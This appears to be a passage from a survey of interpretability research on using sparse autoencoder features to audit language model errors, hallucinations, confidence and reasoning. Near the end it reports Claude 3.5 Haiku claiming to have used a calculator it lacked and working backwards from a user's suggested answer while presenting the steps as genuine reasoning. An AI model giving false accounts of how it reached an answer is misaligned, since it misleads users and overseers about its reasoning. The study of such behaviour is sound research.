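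The direction of the effects is more informative because it can be seen even when no answer flips. If a feature represented a misconception, strengthening it should lower the margin whichever letter the correct answer has. But the direction of the selected features' effects was not detectably more consistent across templates and orders than that of random features. The size of the effects was also erratic, with the margin change growing steadily in only 51.8% of the combinations as the feature was raised by one, two and four standard deviations.

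### HalluSAE

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for a similar kind of feature in *HalluSAE*. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,072 features to detect hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in Gemma 2 9B. First they measured the squared distance between each answer's feature strengths and the average for factual answers. The gap in this distance between hallucinated and factual answers was close to zero up to layer 22, then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. They interpret this as a sudden transition, like a phase change in physics. But squared distances also grow when activations get larger, as they usually do in later layers.

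They used direct logit attribution to select the 100 features in those layers that most favoured wrong answers over correct ones or the reverse, then trained a classifier on the strengths of those features. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.929 on HaluEval and, without retraining, 0.804 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The best rival method scored 0.844 and 0.789.

These are good results for a detector. But Chen and colleagues also call the features "mechanistically responsible" for errors. Direct logit attribution provides some evidence of influence, but they didn't edit any features or otherwise check this by experiment. One of their examples is a feature whose strongest activations all occurred on hallucinated answers containing the year 1993. A feature that responded to the year without making the model choose it could produce the same pattern.

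Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to their own models and layers, skipping the search for a transition. Their version reached a mean AUROC of 0.775, but 100 randomly chosen active features reached 0.761. In these models, information about errors seems to be spread so widely that almost any large group of features can detect them. This may not be true of Gemma 2 9B, because in the original paper random features reached only 0.76 on HaluEval, compared with 0.93 for the method.

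Editing the HalluSAE features at the final token changed the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as editing random features. But the 3,650 edits repaired five answers and broke nine. The repair rate was 0.33%, close to the 0.35% for random features and not detectably higher than the 0.16% for the selected features. The groups aren't quite comparable, because the typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, while the typical feature in the other two groups was active on about 0.13%.

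Of the 711 HalluSAE features that the classifiers used, 95.5% exceeded the artifact limit in every setting where a classifier had used them. Because of how the percentiles work, many ordinary features would also exceed it; we would expect about 59% to do so in a single setting if the scores were unrelated. The HalluSAE features exceeded it in 98.9% of cases, so they follow format or text unusually closely.

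They may still be relevant to the answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that two other open models first settle on an option after reading the choices, and only later match it to a letter. Any feature that helps with this matching has to vary with the letter, so the artifact test is likely to reject it even if it directly causes the model to write "B". Such a feature would help explain why the model wrote that letter, but not why it preferred that option. The artifact test is therefore useful for finding errors in knowledge or reasoning, but when an auditor suspects that the model favours certain letters, the test could reject the feature responsible.

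### Why prediction and influence come apart

A perfect predictor of a model's output may have no effect on it. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing that entry alone doesn't change the output. Researchers can't discover this by observation alone, because the two entries are always equal unless someone edits one of them.

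Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this example and prove a general version. If an edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed activations don't vary, no score based only on observed activations and outputs can determine how large the edit's effect is, or even whether it raises or lowers the output. Better statistics on the same data don't help, but the model's gradients do because they measure how the output responds to small changes that never occurred in the data.

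In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd was a much smaller edit, but it raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues then removed single features in four models. When the output changed, gradients had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. The probes scored below 50% because they used only the final token, so they predicted no change for features active elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong prediction.

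The Gemma 3 audit chose its 55 features using probes and direct logit attribution, neither of which takes later layers into account. Choosing by gradient would probably have found features with larger effects, so the weak results don't rule out a single feature with a stronger effect.

A feature can represent the right property and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested this in a toy model where the true properties were known. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that matched a true property had no effect when edited. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 had no effect.

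### Is the cause spread over many features?

Editing one feature at a time may also fail because many features each contribute a little to the wrong answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, and with the theory described earlier that sparsity favours surface cues. If 50 features each contribute 0.1 to a wrong answer's lead of 5, removing any one of them leaves a lead of 4.9, so each looks unimportant even though together they account for the whole lead.

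Small groups of features can have large effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that Gemma 2 2B has to solve from examples in the prompt, such as matching random words to arbitrary labels. In one dictionary, removing nine selected features together reduced accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, although in one case it fell only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random groups.

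Repairing an error is harder than destroying an ability, because it requires moving the model towards one particular answer. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) tried to raise accuracy by strengthening features that were more active on correct answers. On MMLU, a large set of academic questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 52.2% without steering, 53.0% with one feature and 55.5% with one feature in each layer. The larger gain with more features may suggest that the causes of errors are spread out, but about three quarters of the improvement in one run could have come from answering in the right format. In that run, the unsteered model reached 55.4% when the researchers restricted it to the letters A to D, while steering reached 56.3%.

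Cho and colleagues reply that steering worked almost as well (55.1%) without the features labelled as punctuation, code or other formatting. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because features with labels such as "medical" may also make the model more likely to answer with a letter. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the answers restricted to letters.

Editing more features at once may still not correct an error. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that a probe could detect errors in medical answers, but adding a fixed direction to the residual stream didn't correct them. Two kinds of edit reduced performance, by 12.1 and 3.6 percentage points. A fixed direction can combine the effects of many features, but it applies the same change to every question, and different errors may need different corrections.

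Another limitation is that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested only two layers in each of two small models, which they acknowledge may not represent larger ones. Testing more layers and larger models would be feasible, though expensive. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studies feature labels using Gemma Scope 2 at every layer of the 1B, 12B and 27B models.

### An experiment that could tell these explanations apart

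Such an experiment would need an edit that is known to work, because a failed edit may only mean that the setup is faulty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included a planned check in which steering at the answer's position was supposed to change the answer. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no causal conclusion in either direction. The Gemma 3 audit had no edit known to work. The large margin changes from the HalluSAE features show that the audit's edits could affect the output, but not that any edit at those places could reliably correct an answer.

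Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one template and wrongly in another, with the options in the same order. An auditor can copy the whole activation at the final token from the correct run into the wrong one. In a late layer, this should almost always correct the answer, because it copies the choice of letter. It is more interesting to copy the activation at the end of the list of options, where the model may have selected an option but not yet a letter.

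The auditor would then copy only feature strengths, leaving the reconstruction error unchanged, starting with one feature, then 10, 100 and all of them. They would use gradients on other questions to choose the order of the features, and compare each group with random groups of the same size, with similar activity and equally large edits. Running this at every layer, in models from 1B to 27B parameters, would distinguish the main explanations.

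| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation doesn't repair the answer | The cause is at another layer or token |
| Copying the whole activation works, but copying all the features doesn't | The cause is at least partly in the reconstruction error |
| Repairs increase with the number of selected features and stay well ahead of random groups | The cause is spread over many features |
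| Copying all the features works, but selected groups do no better than random ones | The selected features have no special role in the error |
| A few selected features repair answers, but only in the larger models | The small models were unrepresentative |

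## Can features show whether a model knows an answer or is guessing?

Many wrong answers are plausible guesses that a model writes when it lacks the fact. A guess can read exactly like a remembered fact, so an auditor would like an internal sign that distinguishes the two. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, November 2024), the leading attempt with Gemma Scope, found features in Gemma 2 that respond to whether the model recognises a name. The study used small models from 2024, and some later evidence is less encouraging.

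### Sorting names by what the model can recall

The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences about each one, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are imperfect, because a model can guess a fact correctly or know facts it wasn't asked about.

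They then recorded which Gemma Scope features were active on the last token of each name. The separation score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j^{\text{known}}$ and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the feature is active. A feature that fires on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. For features that detect unknown names, the subtraction runs the other way.

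In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Some features worked only for one type of entity. To find general ones, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature with the highest minimum. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

The known-entity feature found this way fires on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature fires on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

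A further test used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature fired on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B and 55% in Gemma 2 9B, while the known-entity feature fired on 6% and 22%. The unknown-entity feature fired more often, as it should, but it still missed nearly half the titles. Some of these may have looked familiar because they reuse old titles or common phrases. Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat this feature's failure to fire as evidence that the model knows a name.

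A simpler explanation could be that the features only track how predictable a token is, since the last token of a famous name is easy to predict from the tokens before it. Ferrando and colleagues compared feature strengths in Gemma 2 2B with the probability the model had given each token. The correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and almost exactly zero for the unknown-entity feature, and they call both negligible.

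The small correlation is less reassuring for the known-entity feature, which fires on only 0.6% of tokens, because the correlation for such a rare feature is bound to be small. If we treat the feature as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means the tokens it fires on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the others. That is a large difference, although we would also expect it from a feature that really does detect famous names. The result for the unknown-entity feature is better evidence against the simpler explanation.

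### Making the model refuse or invent

The researchers then tested whether these features affect the model's behavior. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information, 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity direction to the activations at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The model then refused almost every time, for all four types of entity. As a control, they made equally strong edits using ten random features.

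Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts. The model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when it was steered.

The dictionaries were trained on activations from the base model, before chat training had taught it to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused a mechanism the base model already had.

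Each of these edits added a vector about twice as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, the result is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$ times as long as the original activation. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so the original content would then reach the next layer at $1/2.24 \approx 45\%$ of its usual strength. Some of the effect may therefore come from weakening everything else the model had represented about the question.

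A smaller edit was enough to make the model refuse in at least one case. When the researchers asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unedited model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, roughly the length of the activation, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player instead of refusing.

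Another experiment avoids adding anything. The researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. For a matrix $W$ and a direction $d$ of length 1, the change is

$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d$$

which subtracts from each row its component along $d$. Refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence that the model normally uses the direction when it refuses, although the change also removes whatever other features had written along it.

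The results replicated only partly in other models. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with weaker effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with an unknown-entity feature increased refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but steering with the known-entity feature did not make the model refuse less.

### Fewer facts fetched from the name

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the features might affect recall. An attention layer has several heads, and each weights the earlier tokens differently. The researchers copied activations from a prompt with a known name into one with an unknown name. They found that early heads collect the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of the later heads promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

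Later attention heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, even for famous names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it.

The researchers tested this with smaller edits, at a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, and compared each feature with ten random ones. The known-entity feature raised attention to the name significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models and seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B lowered it significantly more than nine, so an auditor who relied on the top-ranked feature alone would have missed the effect in that model.

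Gemma 2 2B doesn't report well whether it knows an entity. It leaned towards "Yes" when asked about unknown entities, with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no". Steering shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" in the expected direction, but only slightly.

### A feature for things that nobody has disclosed

The features above respond to names. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature whose strength just before the model begins to reply predicts whether the answer will be correct. They excluded questions the model refused to answer and compared each feature's average strength before correct and incorrect answers, relative to how much the strength varied.

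The best feature came from layer 13 of the older Gemma 2B chat model, in an SAE published separately from Gemma Scope. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Its activation strength distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732, which is far from perfect but good for a single feature. The test excluded basketball players because the model refused nearly all questions about them.

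The researchers found similar features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this time using Gemma Scope. But the test combined errors about known and unknown entities, so an auditor can't tell from the 0.732 figure how well the feature works for familiar names. The researchers also chose the feature only for how well it predicted errors. It directly promotes words related to the unknown, but they report no experiment on whether it makes wrong answers more or less likely.

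### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a sentence to complete about which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it answered "Pickleball", but when they asked in the chat format, it apologised that it could find no record of him.

In the graph, the apology traces back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that fire on almost any chat prompt activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it more strongly. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

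To see how this could go wrong, suppose the chat format contributes 5 to a "can't answer" feature and an unfamiliar name adds 2 (the numbers are invented). The total for Batkin is 7, and the model refuses. Jordan's name subtracts 9, which leaves the feature inactive. A name the model recognises less well might subtract 5.5, and the feature would be just as inactive. The total doesn't depend on whether the model knows the particular fact.

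Lindsey and colleagues think this is what happened when they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, while the known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Suppressing these features on the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model refuse, and activating them on the Batson prompt made it invent a paper.

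The experiments on the sports questions mostly agreed. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, possibly because his known-answer features were still suppressing the refusal. As in many of their other experiments, the researchers needed edits much larger than the features' normal strengths.

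### Recognising a name is not knowing the fact

For an auditor, the Karpathy case is the important one. The known-entity features were active, and the answer was still made up.

In many prompts, a feature on the name couldn't have shown that the model was guessing, even in principle. Ferrando and colleagues selected their features on sentences in which the name comes before the fact in question, as in "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Because a token receives information only from earlier tokens, the feature has the same strength at the end of the name whether the rest of the sentence is about a player's team or his birthplace. If the model knows only the team, the feature can't show that the birthplace is a guess.

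The best measurement of this gap comes from Polish language models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Bielik models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. The study used no SAE. One of its measures is how concentrated a layer's activity is on a few neurons. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, the measure is

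$$\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

One measure of how concentrated activity is across neurons equals 1 if a single neuron is active and $1/N$ if activity is spread evenly over $N$ neurons. The better of this measure and a related one distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00, in every model and for every type of name. Famous names were just as easy to distinguish from obscure real ones, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

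Brzezinka then sampled five one-sentence answers about each famous athlete and had another language model judge them. Brzezinka counted an athlete as correct only if all five answers passed.

| Model size | Probe AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Correct, strict judging | Correct, lenient judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
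| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it rarely described the famous ones without errors. In a typical mistake, it correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but added a world championship he never won. The strict judge also failed some answers because they were cut off, so the lenient figures are probably fairer, but even in those figures there is a wide gap between recognizing athletes and describing them accurately.

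Wrong answers were much harder to detect among the famous names. In the 11B model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.929, but only nine athletes had wrong answers. In the 1.5B model, where right and wrong answers were most evenly balanced, the probe reached only 0.584, worse than one trained on shuffled labels. A detector based on disagreement among the five sampled answers reached up to 0.87, but its test also included obscure and invented names, which makes the task easier.

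These models also made almost no use of their representations of familiarity. In 2,520 answers about athletes, including obscure and invented ones, they refused twice and hedged once. An auditor therefore cannot assume that other models refuse by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

False recognition persists in much newer systems. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of invented names. This is evidence about the models' written output, so it doesn't show whether their internal features also marked the invented names as known.

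An auditor could look for the content of the answer as well as for familiarity. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the activation for one name from that for another and checks which words the difference promotes. For real inventors, it promoted words for facts associated with them, such as alternating current for Tesla, while for fictional ones it promoted only fragments of the name. The model's next-word predictions were also less spread out for the real inventors, but the spread alone couldn't distinguish confident recall from confident fabrication.

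Finding such associations doesn't prove that the model knows the fact. Karpathy is associated with deep learning, and that association probably made the wrong paper look plausible.

### Do detectors work on new kinds of question?

Other researchers have trained detectors on SAE features to recognise unanswerable questions or made-up answers, rather than familiar names. Many of these detectors work well on data like their training data but badly on other data.

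In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2. They picked features that showed whether a passage contained the answer to a question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The best single features were right about 80% of the time. The researchers then tested them on other material, including questions about the ages of famous and unknown actors.

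At layer 31, a few of the top features worked well on the actors, but at layer 20 most did badly. Layer 20 did contain good features for this task, but the search on SQuAD had not found them. A dictionary may therefore contain a useful feature that an auditor can't find without the right kind of examples. Combining more features improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on new data.

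A detector can also score well through a shortcut, such as recognizing the type of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examined RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that should follow a supplied text. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the answers that turned structured data into prose contained made-up content, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-prose answer and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.712, about the same as the 0.711 reached by a classifier on SAE features.

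Within single tasks, the classifier scored between 0.62 and 0.71, so it had learned something beyond the type of task. But when the researchers trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, its score fell to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Probes and other detectors also scored close to chance.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) got better results with a detector called RAGLens in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*. RAGLens takes each feature's highest strength over the answer and keeps the features that carry the most information about whether the answer is faithful to the text. It then learns a separate curve for each feature that converts its strength into a score for made-up content, and adds up the scores. The table gives RAGLens's AUROC on Llama 2 7B, both when the training and test data came from the same dataset and when they came from different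 ones.

| Training data | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found can't explain all of this, because RAGLens also scored 0.82 to 0.88 when Xiong and colleagues trained and tested it on a single RAGTruth task. RAGLens transferred best when trained on RAGTruth, the only one of the three datasets that covers several tasks. But a detector trained on data-to-prose answers scored only 0.54 on summaries.

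These detectors also test whether the supplied text supports a statement, rather than whether the model knows the answer. One RAGLens feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on unsupported numbers and dates, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. The age might still be correct, because the model may remember it from training, so an auditor couldn't conclude from this feature that the model guessed.

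Dubanowska and colleagues recommend targets narrower than hallucination in general, such as whether a model knows a particular entity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the Gemma 2 entity study, took a similar direction in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes on raw activations, rather than SAE features, to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them.

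On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures disagreement between sampled answers. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which they had not seen in training. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short trivia questions, but probes trained only on short questions did much worse on long answers. An auditor checking long reports therefore needs labelled examples from long text, which are expensive. Obeso and colleagues labelled theirs using a language model with web search, and its labels matched a human checker's on 84% of a sample of 50.

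## Does a confident answer rest on sound reasoning inside the model?

A model that knows the relevant facts doesn't always use them. It may choose an option because of its position in the list, or because the user suggested it, and express the same confidence as if it had worked the answer out. An auditor therefore needs different evidence for how confident a model is and for how it reached its answer.

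### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. Token probability is the probability the softmax gives to the answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm 80% sure". Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

Token probability is easy to read when the answer is a single letter. In free text, several wordings can express the same answer. If a model gives 45% to "NYC" and 45% to "New York", neither wording reaches 50%, although together they give the city 90%. The training that turns a base model into an assistant often distorts these probabilities too (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*).

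An auditor can ask a model how confident it is without access to its internals, but the stated confidence may not match what the model does. Hu and colleagues describe prompts in which a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. Models correctly give the 70% when asked, but they use different probabilities when they simulate the coin.

Agreement requires several runs, and there is more than one way to score it. The simplest score is the share of the most common answer. Semantic entropy instead groups the answers by meaning and calculates

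$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a model answers a question five times. If three answers match and the other two match each other, the most common answer has a share of 60% and the entropy is 0.67. If the other two differ from each other, the share is still 60%, but the entropy rises to 0.95. Hu and colleagues would call the share a measure of confidence, which concerns one particular answer, and the entropy a measure of uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers.

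Some researchers train models to state confidence that matches how much their sampled answers agree. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) measures this agreement with a version of entropy that treats 52 and 53 as different answers, although a general measure of similarity in meaning would place them close together. It trains only the words that express uncertainty, and its target depends on how much the sampled answers vary, not on whether they are right. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would therefore learn to state high confidence in it. After this training, the half of the answers with the highest stated confidence were right 57% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 65% on TriviaQA.

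All three measures can be high for a wrong answer. A model that has learned the misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia may give "Sydney" a high probability, say it is sure, and repeat the answer every time.

### What calibration leaves open

Of 100 answers that a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, about 90 are right. The expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this ideal by sorting its answers into bands of similar confidence:

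$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The error is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

A calibrated model can still reach its answers through poor reasoning. Suppose the longest option is correct for 90 of the 100 questions on a medical test. A model that always picks the longest option with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on this test, even though it uses no medical knowledge. If the longest option is correct only 25% of the time on the next test, the same model will be 90% confident and 25% accurate. An auditor who had looked at the features behind a few of the earlier answers might have noticed that those features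 tracked option length.

Calibration can also hide differences between answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 correctly from memory and 20 by guessing. If half the guesses are right, it has 90 correct answers. It is calibrated if it reports 90% confidence on all 100, but that confidence doesn't show which answers were guesses.

### Looking for confidence among the features

If an SAE had a feature for confidence, an auditor could look at what activates it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (February 2026) searched for such features in *The Confidence Manifold*, as part of a larger study of how models represent correctness.

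The study covered 11 open models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Its main dataset was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers supplied correct and incorrect answers and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Probes on these activations distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97, depending on the model.

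A simpler rule did about as well. After reducing the activations to a few dimensions, the researchers averaged those for correct answers and those for incorrect ones. They then scored a new activation by its distances $r_c$ and $r_i$ from the correct and incorrect averages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{-r_c}}{e^{-r_c} + e^{-r_i}}$$

An activation at distance 1 from the correct average and 2 from the incorrect one scores 0.73. The formula doesn't guarantee that this score is a calibrated probability, though it looks like one. Doubling every distance would raise the score to 0.88 without adding any evidence.

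The internal signal was most useful on questions that invite confident mistakes, such as those in TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues also asked Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, whether each answer was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". On TruthfulQA, this probability had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while the distance rule had 0.93. On three ordinary question sets, the probability scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as the distance rule.

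The researchers searched a published dictionary of features for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the 11 models. Of the dictionary's 24,576 features, 307 were significantly correlated with correctness. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance ($0.238^2 = 0.057$), while probes explained more than 35%. The researchers conclude that confidence is distributed across many features.

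That may well be right, but the comparison is uneven because the probe uses the whole activation, while each feature is tested alone. If features are uncorrelated, the variance they explain adds up, so seven features at 5% each would match the probe's 35%. Real features overlap, so it would probably take more than seven, but the result doesn't show whether it would take ten or a thousand.

The layers also differ, since the dictionary was for layer 6 and the best layer for a GPT-2 probe was layer 11. The researchers' GPT-2 probes scored 0.70 halfway through the model and 0.77 at the end, so part of the gap may come from the choice of layer. A fairer test would train one probe on all the features and another on the raw activations at the same layer. If the two did equally well, the features would contain the information, even if it was spread across many of them. If the feature probe did worse,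 some of the information would probably be in the reconstruction error. Gemma 2 2B would suit this test because it is one of the 11 models and Gemma Scope covers all its layers.

### Directions for doubt and for correctness

Cho and colleagues associate wrong answers with features that respond to hedging, other markers of uncertainty and abstract concepts, and correct answers with features that respond to names, numbers and specific facts. Because the researchers supplied the answers, a hedging feature may have responded only to cautious wording in the text, so its activity doesn't show that the model was uncertain.

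An auditor could get closer to the model's own doubt by using replies that the model wrote itself. The auditor would average the activations just before hedged replies, do the same for replies without hedging, and subtract:

$$v_{\text{hedge}} = \bar{x}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{x}_{\text{unhedged}}$$

Repeating the calculation with wrong and right replies gives a direction for error. If the hedging and error directions have a cosine similarity near 1 at the same layer, the model tends to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. If the similarity is near 0, hedging is mostly style, and the auditor shouldn't treat a confident tone as evidence that the answer is right. Both directions could still reflect the topic, so the auditor would need hedged and unhedged replies on the same subjects.

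There is some evidence that a direction for correctness affects what a model writes. Cho and colleagues added such a direction at every token while the chat version of Qwen2-7B answered 617 questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 52% when they steered towards correctness and 61% when they steered away from it. Adding a random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. But probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on three other question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66, so a direction that works for misconceptions is not a general measure of confidence.

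Confidence can also change while the reasons for an answer stay the same. Suppose a late component of the model multiplies every logit by 1.5. If there is only one other candidate answer, a margin of 2 becomes 3 and the probability of the preferred answer rises from 88% to 95%, although everything that led the model to prefer it is unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues, whom Cho and colleagues cite, found neurons that regulate confidence, and the late feature that made "Austin" less likely in the Dallas graph may have a similar role. An auditor should therefore explain separately why one answer beat another and why the margin was so large.

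### When written steps and internal steps differ

Reading a model's written reasoning seems like an easier way to check how it reached an answer. The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas prompt compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its attribution graphs.

The model was first asked to add 36 and 59. In the graph, one route estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. A second route worked out the last digit, using features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95.

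The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows that the model used a different one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process.

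The model's explanation was inaccurate, but its internal method was sound. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the right last digit and an estimate within 5 of the true sum are enough to determine the answer. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from the mismatch that 95 was a lucky guess.

The digit feature also appears to do the same job elsewhere. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year from the volume number. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so for volume 36 the model had to add 6 and 9 to get the last digit of 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. A feature that has the expected effect in such different contexts is much better evidence of a general method than one that works in only a single prompt.

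The result was less reassuring on a harder problem, in which the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers think it was guessing, but they say their method could have missed part of the computation.

In another version, the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 as the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4. Features for the suggested 4 and for the later multiplication by 5 activated a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted "8" as the next digit. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps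 consistently led to the new one.

In radians, the true cosine is about 0.755. The model's figure was not far off, so an auditor who checked only whether it was plausible might have accepted it.

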